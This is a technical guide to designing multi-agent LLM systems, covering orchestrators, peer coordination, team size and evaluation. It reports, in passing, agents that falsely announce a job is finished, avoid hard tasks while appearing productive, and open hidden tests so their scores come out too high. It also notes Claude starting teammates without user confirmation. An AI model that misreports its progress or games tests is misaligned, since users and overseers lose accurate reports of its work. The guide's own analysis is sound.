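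In a second experiment, an orchestrator had to choose at each step which of seven subagents should act next. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities it gives to the seven, its scheduling entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇)

The entropy is 0 when the orchestrator gives one agent all the probability, 1 when it divides the probability evenly between two, and about 2.8 when all seven are equally likely. The orchestrator can still choose the wrong agent when entropy is low.

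Zhu and colleagues modelled how average entropy changes over time t:

H(t) = A·e^(−γt)·sin(ωt + φ) + β·ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is a swing that fades as the orchestrator works out how to approach the task. The second grows as text builds up in the orchestrator's context, quickly at first and then more slowly. H₀ is a constant level of uncertainty. The curve fits the data closely, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation, because a curve with six adjustable parameters could fit many different patterns over the six steps the researchers used.

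The accuracy measurements don't depend on the curve. They come from tasks the researchers built backwards from a known answer so they could check every step. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 92% of the time at the first step but only 22% at the second, where an orchestrator first has to act on a report. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy stayed between about 40% and 55% at the third and fourth steps.

The fitted size of the swing (A) fell from 3.16 to 0.49 when the researchers replaced the subagents' reports with clean, correct evidence, and rose to 9.85 when they inserted errors. Shortening or cleaning up the reports may therefore steady an orchestrator more than rewriting its instructions would.

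More reasoning didn't help the orchestrator either. GPT-5 got 30.2% of steps right on its low reasoning setting and 25.1% on its high one, and the low setting used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think the model's own reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports in its context. But Anthropic found that longer thinking improved its research agents' reasoning and their ability to follow instructions. The two tests used different models and tasks, so a developer should try both settings.

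Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, based on one incident in his own work, that in long jobs a subagent helps mainly by keeping text out of the orchestrator's context, and that the time it saves matters less. By this standard, a subagent that returns its whole log has done little good, even if it finished quickly.

### Adding layers of management

Dividing an orchestrator's job can lighten its load. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organizes agents like a company with three layers. In the first, a chief executive officer, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer, all agents, plan the work and choose who does it. In the second, a drafter writes an answer, a reviewer checks it, and a specialist helps if necessary. In the third, one agent writes the final answer and another checks its format. The paper compares this hierarchy with a single agent and with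 a flat team, in which the same agents discuss the question as equals.

They used three tests: MuSiQue, where the answer depends on several paragraphs, MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. GPT-OSS-120B got these results:

| Test | Single agent: score | Flat team: score | Hierarchy: score | Tokens per question (single / flat / hierarchy) |
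|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 2,687 / 25,209 / 12,046 |
| MuSR | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 1,328 / 12,700 / 5,994 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 425 / 13,021 / 3,318 |

Across three models and three tests, the hierarchy outscored the flat team in seven of nine cases and used 46 to 79% fewer tokens. Both losses were on MuSR, where GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 8B did better in open discussion. The hierarchy also outscored the single agent in all nine cases, but used 4 to 22 times as many tokens.

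The large gain on SQuAD 2.0 came partly from declining to answer unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS-120B declined 37% of them in the hierarchy, while the flat team and the single agent declined none. A single agent that never declines may only need better instructions. The score also measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so wordy answers lose points. An agent whose only job is to write the final answer in the right form probably helps with that. The hierarchy controlled a wordy team well, but Wang and colleagues' results don't show that a job one agent could do needs three layers.

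### Signs that an orchestrator is the wrong choice or is overloaded

Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and watching where it falls short. An orchestrator is probably the wrong choice if one agent could read everything the job requires, as in the questions about book dates. It is also a poor choice if the orchestrator has to do most of the work before it can write a useful brief, or if most of its messages only relay one subagent's questions to another. In the last case, the subagents should talk to each other directly, or one agent should do both parts.

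Overload tends to develop during a run, so a developer has to compare early steps in the log with later ones:

- Later briefs leave out constraints that the first ones included.
- The orchestrator sends out the same question in slightly different words, or asks again for something that a subagent has already reported.
- It replaces a subagent's finding with its own recollection and gives no evidence.
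- It skips a specialist that its instructions tell it to use, or calls the specialists in the wrong order. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found both failures in simulated office work.
- It loses track of which parts are finished, and then repeats them or stops too early. Zhu and colleagues saw this in their failed runs.

If these signs appear, the developer can first ask for shorter reports, with the details in files. If that isn't enough, the developer can have the orchestrator save a summary of what is done, what remains open and what constraints apply, then start a new orchestrator from that summary and the original request. A larger context window may postpone the trouble, but it won't help if the same errors appear at the second step, when the window is nearly empty.

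## Running a team of peers

Without an orchestrator, no agent has to read everyone's reports, but the peers need another way to work out which parts of the job are taken, which choices are still open and whether the job is finished. Developers can give them a shared task list, a message channel, a debate with fixed rounds or a bidding procedure, and often combine several.

### Claiming tasks from a shared list

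The simplest way to coordinate peers is a shared task list. Each agent claims an open task, does the work and marks it done. Two agents may read the list at the same moment and claim the same task, so the software adds a lock, a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. In the agent teams of Anthropic's Claude Code, a task can also depend on others, and no agent can claim it until those are complete.

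A lock stops two agents from doing the same task, but it doesn't determine who makes a decision that affects two tasks. If one subagent claims the server and another the client, neither is responsible for choosing the date format that both use. The developer can make choosing the format a separate task that the server and client tasks depend on.

An empty task list is weak evidence that the job is finished, because agents sometimes close tasks too early. The peers in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) saw the latest test results at the start of every round, and their job ended only when the tests passed and an agent had marked it complete.

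### Messages and debate

Direct messages let peers settle questions the list leaves open. In Claude Code, an agent has to message each recipient separately, so if five agents each inform all the others, they send 20 messages, and 16 agents send 240. Each agent then decides its own part. A message channel has no built-in end, so the exchange stops when the agents have nothing more to send or reach a limit.

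In a debate, agents exchange messages in rounds. Each agent gives its answer and reasons, reads what the others wrote, and answers again. In Anthropic's example, an app exits after one message when it should stay connected. Five teammates each investigate a different cause, try to disprove the others' theories, and write down any consensus they reach. A single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, and agents that investigate in sequence tend to favor the first theory.

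In Anthropic's example, the debate ends only when the agents agree, and they can agree before they have seen the evidence. A developer can instead end the debate when a full round passes without any agent changing its answer, and set a maximum of two or three rounds. As the hidden-fact puzzles showed, two rounds can be enough if the agents state their facts in the first one. The developer also has to decide in advance what happens if the agents still disagree. The agents can vote, but a test is better where one exists. With the failing app, an agent can try the repair that follows from each remaining theory and check whether the app stays connected.

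### Bidding for work

Bidding is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a bidding system for networks of computers in which no machine has enough information to solve the whole problem. A machine with a task to hand out becomes that task's manager and announces it with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. The others decide for themselves whether to bid, and each idle machine picks the announcement that suits it best. The manager awards the contract as soon as it gets a satisfactory bid, and otherwise waits for more until the deadline. The winner can split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too.

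Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some machines have sensors but little processing power, and others can process signals but have no sensors. Both sides influence the match, because the sensor machines bid to the nearest manager and each manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a good variety of sensors.

Under this protocol, each task has a centre, but the team has no permanent one. Bidding makes sense when the agents differ in their tools or in what they have already read. If they all run on the same model with the same tools, their bids will hardly differ, and a lock can assign the tasks with fewer messages. Agents also describe themselves when they bid, so those that favour their own part have a reason to inflate their bids.

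| Device | Who decides | Messages among n agents | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task list with locks | Each agent picks a task, and a program settles ties | No direct messages, two updates to the list per task | No open tasks, ideally with the tests passing |
| Direct messages | Each agent, for its own part | Up to n(n − 1) whenever everyone informs everyone | The agents stop, or a limit stops them |
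| Debate over d rounds | All agents, by consensus or vote | Up to d × n(n − 1) | Nobody changes their answer, or round d is over |
| Contract net | The manager of each task, among the agents that chose to bid | Up to 2n − 1 per task, plus the result | The manager awards the contract, and the winner reports back |

With 16 agents, assigning one task by bidding takes at most 31 messages (15 announcements, 15 bids and an award). Three rounds of debate take up to 720 messages.

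A related method did well in a simulated game in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), where language models defended a perimeter against intruders. One team used an auction and had to agree on its outcome, another obeyed a language model acting as central commander, and the third team's defenders acted independently. Intruders got past the auction team least often. The paper attributes this to combining language models with an external procedure for resolving conflicts, since agents that only chat often fail to coordinate. But a defender can presumably base its bid on something measurable, such as its distance from an intruder, while a coding agent has no comparable number for how well it would fix a bug.

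### Cursor's flat team

In early 2026, two developers published accounts of large coding projects with many agents and, at least at first, no orchestrator. One of them, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wanted agents to build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of the work and repeatedly announced success when it was far from finished, so he tried a team of equals.

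In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or updated the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin then let agents read the file freely and had the system reject a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress.

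Lin gave up on making the agents equal and tried several other structures, which *Towards self-driving codebases* describes in more detail. In the first, a planner wrote the plan, an executor carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle. That system moved at the pace of its slowest worker. Lin then merged the planner into the executor, which had so many duties that it sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself, or claimed that the job was finished.

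In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a single report that includes its concerns and any departures from the task.

Hundreds of agents at once worked this way for about a week, making up to 1,000 changes an hour and writing more than a million lines of code. Lin expected imperfections in the browser and didn't intend outsiders to use it. He also tolerated a small, steady rate of errors. When he required every change to be perfect, many agents rushed to fix the same mistake and overwrote one another's work.

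Cursor made planning hierarchical but left merging to the workers. It had added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Lin removed it because the workers could resolve conflicting edits themselves. He also changed the prompts and models, so we can't tell from his account how much of the improvement came from the structure.

### A C compiler without an orchestrator

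*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked as peers, with no orchestrator. They wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. The agents couldn't message each other, but they kept notes on their progress in shared files.

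Locks may have worked better here than at Cursor because each one covered a single task. At Cursor, one lock protected the file that every agent had to update, so an agent that forgot to release it held up the team. Carlini's agents also had little need to negotiate, since the project started with large sets of tests and each agent could pick a different failing test.

The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is one large program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, and the program could narrow it down further. Each agent could then look for different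 bugs in different files, so the test program divided the work much as an orchestrator would have.

The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on x86 processors, and the code it generates runs less efficiently than what GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, even after Carlini added automatic checks. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and likened it to the work of a strong undergraduate team, in a passage quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

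Yan objects that these demonstrations have a simple success criterion that a program can check, which most real software lacks. This fits the compiler, since GCC could supply correct results for comparison. Lin's browser also supports the objection, because its tests left parts of success undefined. When his instructions asked only for an implementation of web standards, agents spent their time on obscure features that few sites use, and they neglected speed until he set explicit limits. Lin had to define success in these areas himself, and a team of peers has no orchestrator to notice when a definition is missing.

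### What *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* measured

The strongest published claim for self-organizing agents comes from Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. She ran more than 25,000 tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were written for the experiment, and ranged from reviewing the security of a software interface to settling a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a finance chief and the lawyers. She tested eight ways to coordinate and reports four in detail:

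| Protocol | What an agent knows when it acts | Model calls for N agents | Score in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | N, one after another | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The role that a central agent gave it | N + 1 | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others say they intend to take | 2N | 0.510 |
| Shared | Which roles agents took in earlier tasks | N, all at once | 0.503 |

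In the sequential protocol, the designer fixes the order, but each agent chooses its own role and may decline to contribute. The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini. A separate language model gave each answer one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1.

With 16 agents and stronger models, the sequential protocol again did better than the coordinator. It scored 0.875 to the coordinator's 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5. Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is better information than a plan or a stated intention, because it can't change afterwards.

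These results give little support to negotiation among peers. In the pilot, the coordinator did better than both protocols in which agents acted at the same time, and the winning protocol is a relay with no negotiation. The gain from working in turn agrees with what Mediratta and colleagues found in shared code. Working in turn is slower, because the sixteenth agent has to wait for fifteen others. Dochkina suggests letting small groups work in parallel, with each group reading all the earlier groups' work, but she hasn't tested this.

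Letting agents choose their own roles also helped only some models. In a test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 fell from 0.574 with fixed roles to 0.519 with free ones. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need more structure. On the simplest tasks, scores stayed at about 0.96 as teams grew from 64 to 256 agents. At 256, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing.

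The scores deserve some doubt. In one test with imposed structures, the judge gave GPT-4.1-mini 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, only 0.689. Dochkina's explanation is that strong models do badly when a structure constrains them, but DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.978 in the same test. She also warns that such judges may prefer long answers, which could favour a relay, where each agent adds to what it has read. No human checked the scores. The smallest team had four agents, so the experiment can't show whether one agent would have done as well.

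It is uncertain how far the results apply to agents with tools, since Dochkina describes no tools and her agents produced written analyses and plans. If two agents propose different date formats in a plan, the judge may take off a point, but the same mismatch in a program can leave a calendar empty. Later agents in a relay can also read every earlier answer in full when each is a page long, but this is much harder when each earlier agent has changed fifty files. The sequential protocol suits reviews, plans and reports, and its results are one more reason to have agents work in turn on code.

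### Are swarms a distraction?

In each of the best results for peers, a program or a fixed rule coordinated the agents. Carlini used lock files and tests, Dochkina's best protocol had a fixed order, and the perimeter defenders used an auction. These results are consistent with Yan's view that freely negotiating swarms are mostly a distraction. When agents had to coordinate through free conversation, as in the coding pairs of Khatua and colleagues, they did much worse than one agent alone.

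But Yan goes further and expects managers to direct the work in practical teams. Carlini's compiler is evidence that a manager isn't always necessary, at least when the tests supply a long list of separate problems. A manager is also hard to arrange when separate developers each send an agent into the same code. Mediratta and colleagues argue that a central coordinator collecting thousands of independent requests would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

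### How negotiation fails, and where to look

Lateral coordination fails in a few recurring ways. A developer can spot most of them by comparing the messages and the task list with the changes the agents made.

| Failure | What the logs show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Several agents make nearly the same change within a short time, often under differently named tasks | Split the task further, or give each agent its own set of files |
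| Conflicting edits | The same lines switch back and forth between versions, and a test passes, fails and passes again | Let one agent finish before the next starts |
| Avoiding hard tasks | Many small changes, while the same tests keep failing and the oldest tasks stay open | Make one agent responsible for each hard task until it is done |
| Agreement on a wrong answer | Answers converge early, and later messages endorse the leading view without new evidence | Collect facts before opinions, and test the answer |
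| Talk that doesn't end | Long runs of messages with no file read, edit or test between them | Limit the rounds, and name who decides when they run out |

Agents that avoid hard tasks can still look productive, because the number of changes goes up even when the project makes no progress. The number of failing tests over time is more informative. A team's agreement on a wrong answer is harder to catch, since the log of a quick agreement looks the same whether the team was right or wrong. The developer can check whether agents shared the facts that only they had.

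Locking problems also leave traces. If a task stays claimed long after its owner's last action, the agent has probably crashed or forgotten it. If most agents are waiting, the lock probably covers too much. In a milder version of the first problem, which Anthropic lists among the known faults of Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate finishes its work but doesn't mark the task as complete, so tasks that depend on it never start.

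### Agent teams in late 2026

Among the products described here, Claude Code's agent teams come closest to a team of peers, but they are hybrids because the same agent leads for the whole session and teammates can't start teams of their own. A teammate gets the project's general instructions and a brief from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user.

Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates and five or six tasks for each, with every teammate responsible for different files. It also suggests beginning with research or code review, where teammates don't write code in parallel. Teammates may stop after an error, and the lead may start doing the work itself or declare the job finished too early. A developer can attach a program that runs whenever an agent marks a task as complete and blocks completion if, say, the tests fail.

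Messages between teammates don't carry the user's authority. Claude Code labels each one as coming from another agent, and a teammate can't approve an action for the user or get around a refusal by asking another teammate to act instead. When a teammate has to submit a plan before it edits anything, Claude Code approves the plan automatically and the lead doesn't review it, so a user who wants the plan checked has to read it. The usual permission checks still apply to the edits.

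When agent teams are enabled, developers may also get teammates they didn't ask for. Claude sometimes names an ordinary subagent so that it can message the subagent later, and the named subagent then starts as a teammate without asking the user to confirm. Each active teammate increases token use.

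## Setting the number of agents and the span of control

An extra agent helps a team if it takes over work from the others. But it also needs a brief, and another agent has to read its reports. As the team grows, each new agent has less work to take over, while the briefing and reading keep growing. Past a certain size, adding an agent makes the team slower, more expensive or worse at its task.

### Counting the links

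An orchestrator with n subagents has n links, one to each subagent. A team of n peers has n(n − 1)/2 links, because each agent can talk to n − 1 others and each link joins two agents. That makes 20 links for an orchestrator with 20 subagents and 190 for 20 peers. Frederick Brooks used the second formula in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on software projects, to help explain why adding people to a late project makes it later.

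An orchestrator's span of control is the number of subagents it directs. The term comes from management, where it means the number of people who report to one manager. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted a manager's relationships with each subordinate and with every combination of subordinates, plus those among the subordinates. For n subordinates, the total is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1), which is 100 for five and 222 for six, so he advised managers to supervise no more than about five people. His formula isn't based on observation, and it treats every relationship as equally demanding.

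An orchestrator avoids most of these relationships because its subagents report only to it. But any two of their reports can contradict each other, and 20 reports form 190 pairs. The orchestrator has to find conflicts that peers might have settled between themselves.

Peers don't use all their links equally. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages in 1,902 runs of coding teams that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one task, the teams sent an average of 6.1 messages with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Much of this growth came from an early round of introductions. On another task, a chain of sixteen steps, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly broadcast to everyone at once.

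The amount of reading still grew. The eight-agent teams sent about 35 direct messages and 12 broadcasts, and the sixteen-agent teams sent about 12 direct messages and 34 broadcasts. If every recipient reads every message, that makes about 120 reads in the smaller team and 520 in the larger one.

### How many reports fit in one window

The context window sets one limit on the span of control. As an illustration, suppose an orchestrator has a window of 200,000 tokens and reserves 40,000 for its instructions, its plan and the final answer. Each subagent sends a 2,000-token report in each of 4 rounds, or 8,000 tokens in total. The remaining 160,000 tokens then hold the reports of 20 subagents. In general, the largest span is

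n = (window − reserve) / (report length × rounds)

If the orchestrator also writes each subagent a 500-token brief in every round, and the briefs stay in its context window, the limit falls to 16. Shorter reports raise the limit but are more likely to omit details such as the calendar's date format.

### How long the orchestrator takes

Time sets a second limit. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a job takes 120 minutes of work, which divides evenly among the subagents. Each subagent also costs the orchestrator 1.2 minutes for writing its brief and reading its report. The total time is

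120/n + 1.2n

| Subagents (n) | Minutes of work for each subagent | Minutes for the orchestrator | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.2 | 121.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 9 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 24.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 20 | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The total time is lowest at n = 10, where the two terms are equal. For any amount of work W and orchestrator time c per subagent, the fastest team has √(W/c) subagents, so doubling that number requires cutting c to a quarter. A developer would usually stop adding subagents before reaching this minimum, because going from five to ten saves six minutes in total and the tenth saves only about eight seconds.

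Most jobs also include work that agents can't share. Amdahl's law, a result from parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speedup when a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on s processors:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, if half the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can at most double the speed. The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, so real teams will probably speed up less.

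Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this using three models, with teams of one to five agents working on sets of 20 programming subtasks. They varied how many subtasks depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup over one agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. On the jobs with the most dependencies, even teams with assigned subtasks used 5.83 times as many tokens on average for a speedup of 1.13.

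Running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result either. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but saved no more time.

### Adding a second layer

An orchestrator can reach more subagents by directing other orchestrators. In the window illustration, 20 middle orchestrators with 20 subagents each make a team of 400 subagents. In the time illustration, with 5 middle orchestrators and 5 subagents under each, the work takes 4.8 minutes and each of the two layers of orchestrators adds 6 minutes. The total falls from 24 minutes to 16.8, but the top orchestrator now has 30 agents below it instead of 10.

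The drawback is that the top orchestrator reads summaries of summaries. The 400 subagents write 3.2 million tokens of reports, and only 160,000 tokens, one twentieth of the total, reach the top. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has a 64% chance of surviving two summaries. A warning from one subagent to a subagent in another group also takes four messages instead of two. Details can also change on the way up. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that merging summaries in layers can amplify invented facts.

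### Early measurements of team size

The best-known early study is Qian and colleagues' *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which introduced MacNet. In MacNet, agents take turns improving a piece of work, and each connection between two agents has its own critic. Using GPT-3.5, the researchers increased the network from 1 to 64 positions. When every position was connected to every other, the largest network had over a thousand agents, including the critics.

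As agents were added, quality followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents, and the researchers considered 16 positions a reasonable choice. To keep the context small, each agent passed on only the finished work, without the discussion behind it. This may explain why wide, star-shaped networks did better than deep trees, where agents lost track of distant work and sometimes restored old versions.

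MacNet's curve is weak guidance for a team that divides a job, because its agents all refined the same answer. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, short functions, small programs and sentence writing. The answers became 7.5 times as long as the number of positions rose from 1 to 16, and some of the scoring favoured length.

Other early results varied. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one study in which debate worked best with four agents and another in which four did slightly worse than two. In a third, where the agents simply voted, accuracy improved modestly as their number rose to 40.

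Agents that answer the same question often make the same mistakes, which limits how much such teams can gain. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, convert n agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective team size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how far the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.5, thirty agents count as about 1.9 independent agents, and adding more never raises the count above 2. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, thirty debating agents produced no more variety of answers than one agent on hard multiple-choice questions. On free-form maths problems, thirty agents that revised their answers without seeing each other's counted as about six, while debating agents counted as fewer than two.

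Combining different models helped, but changing how the agents communicated did not. The experiments used mostly small models without tools, and they tested repeated answers rather than divided work. Within those limits, tests with up to five agents predicted the effective size of teams of up to thirty, with an average error of 12% or less.

### Teams that use tools

Studies of agents with tools vary the team size less widely, and their results depend heavily on how the work is divided. Destefanis and Aste gave teams a calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten. Every failure was over whether to round at each step or only at the end. The instructions that settled this were split between the seventh and eighth agents, and the teams discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. Dividing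 eight steps between two agents creates one boundary where instructions can be split this way, and dividing them among eight creates seven.

Spare agents also added messages. When a task had only four parts, four agents in a team of eight had nothing to contribute, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Many agents opened the hidden tests in these runs, so the success rates are probably too high.

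In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) ran teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications with Kimi K2. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, which they call the optimal team size. But total tokens rose with every increase in size, and the user pays for the total. Tokens per agent also don't measure quality, so the result is no reason to prefer eight agents to one. Beyond about eight agents, though, total tokens grew faster than the number of agents.

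Wide teams did better on searches whose results a program can check. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), agents had two hours to reduce the number of simulated processor cycles a small program needed. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 1,333 cycles for $39.20. The same model directing 20 workers on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse, reaching 1,366 cycles for $82.12. When the workers ran on more efficient software, the team reached 1,127 cycles for $60.11, which is 15% fewer cycles than the single agent at a 53% higher cost. Each arrangement had only one run, so the ranking could change on a repeat.

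*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a physics search by groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents that could build on one another's findings. The groups outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions and tools. On one physical model, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. On another, the group of 5 scored highest, with 16.29, compared with 15.62 for 18 agents and 16.05 for 48.

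*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents on research tasks and found that larger teams generally did better. But three agents beat five with Qwen3-32B, and five beat seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about the fifth task. Cost rose with every increase in team size.

If the total budget stays fixed, adding agents also leaves less for each one. Kim and colleagues ran trials of about 4,800 reasoning tokens each and concluded that, with more than three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens left for its own reasoning.

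### Systems with hundreds of agents

*MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used about 590 agents to write policies for an imaginary country. A boss agent divides the work among administrators, which can recruit further agents and check their results. Using GPT-4o-mini, the system produced a complete set of policies in 2,991 seconds. It used 8.8 million tokens, more than 95% of which were text that the agents read.

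Five language models judged an average of 27.4 of the 31 policies reasonable. Wang and colleagues checked these judges by asking them to tell real policies from conversations and meeting summaries, which shows mainly that the judges can recognize a policy. Nobody tested whether the policies would work, or whether twenty agents could have written equally good ones. The boss agent also partly determined the size of the team. For example, in its brief for the health minister, it suggested recruiting lots of citizens to test health initiatives.

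Without its hierarchy, MegaAgent used 19 agents and produced incomplete policies, which suggests that the layers helped it use a large team. On a task with a clearer test, building a playable board game, it used only seven agents and was the only one of five systems to finish.

Commercial developers now claim similar numbers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI says the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 can start up to 100 subagents and Kimi K2.6 can run 300. These are maximums, so developers can't infer from them how many subagents improve a typical result, and Moonshot hasn't published the full training method.

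Large groups do worst when each agent's decision depends on those of its neighbours. *AgentsNet* (2025) gave networks of agents problems such as electing a leader or reaching a consensus, and let each agent message only its neighbours. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily to nearly zero as the networks grew from 20 to 100 agents.

### Longer windows and stronger models

Longer context windows let an orchestrator hold more reports. In the earlier illustration, a million-token window allows 120 subagents instead of 20. Akay and colleagues built a system with one subagent for each document and a second layer for merging reports. With the million-token window of Gemini 2.5 Pro, all the reports in their tests fitted into one merge, so they never needed the second layer. The system scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for a single model that read every document, and cost 38% as much.

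A longer context window doesn't change the best span in the time calculation, which stays at ten until the orchestrator handles each subagent faster. It also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since Zhu and colleagues' orchestrators often chose badly even when their windows were nearly empty.

Stronger subagents may not help much if the orchestrator is the weak point. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0 on GAIA, a test of questions that require tools, when its subagents had 1.7 billion parameters, and 23.6 when they had 32 billion. Letting the orchestrator reason before it acted made more difference. Stronger models also let a single agent do more alone, so a team has less to add.

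The evidence for a larger useful span of control is therefore indirect. Context windows are now large enough for wide teams on jobs with many independent parts, short reports and an easy way to check results, such as having each agent read one document or search for a faster program. Adding agents helps little when each step depends on the one before, whatever the model.

### A procedure for choosing the number

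1. Run one agent on a sample of typical jobs, and record the quality, time and total tokens. Then count the parts of each job that an agent could finish without waiting for another. That number is the largest team worth trying. For research questions, Anthropic's rules are a reasonable first guess.

2. Take the length of the reports and the orchestrator's minutes per subagent from the logs of a small team, and put them into the two formulas above. The lower result is an upper limit on the span.

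3. Add subagents in steps, such as two, four and eight, and repeat each job several times. In Destefanis and Aste's study, even ten runs of one arrangement left a margin of about 30 percentage points on its success rate. Test the instructions again at each size, because improvements may not carry over. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), automatically improved prompts raised the score of an orchestrated team of two by 5 points and lowered that of a team of ten by 12.

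4. Stop when the next step gains less than its extra tokens are worth. Compare the team's time with that of the single agent. Comparing it with the combined time of all the subagents is misleading, because subagents that repeat each other's work make the speedup look larger, as *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) warns.

5. Look for overload even if the score is still rising. Finished subagents may wait a long time for the orchestrator to read their reports, or the team may open new questions faster than it closes old ones. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) found the second pattern in groups of 8 to 512 agents, where delegation and disagreement outgrew the merging of results. Shorten the reports or remove subagents first, and add a second layer only if the job still has independent parts that nobody has taken.

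## Testing one architecture against another

Finding the best size for an orchestrated team doesn't show whether a team of peers or a single agent would have done better. To find out, the developer has to run all three on the same jobs. Published comparisons can suggest where to start, but many change more than the architecture. Anthropic's 90.2% gain, for example, came from a team that used far more tokens than the single agent.

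### Setting up a fair comparison

The arrangements should all have the same model, tools and background information, so that they differ only in who exchanges messages and who decides. The prompts can't be quite identical, because an orchestrator needs instructions for delegating. The developer can tune the prompts, as long as each arrangement gets the same effort and the test uses different jobs from the tuning.

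The token budget should also be equal, counting all the text the agents read and write. If the team uses 300,000 tokens, the single agent should get 300,000 too, which it may use for a second and third attempt.

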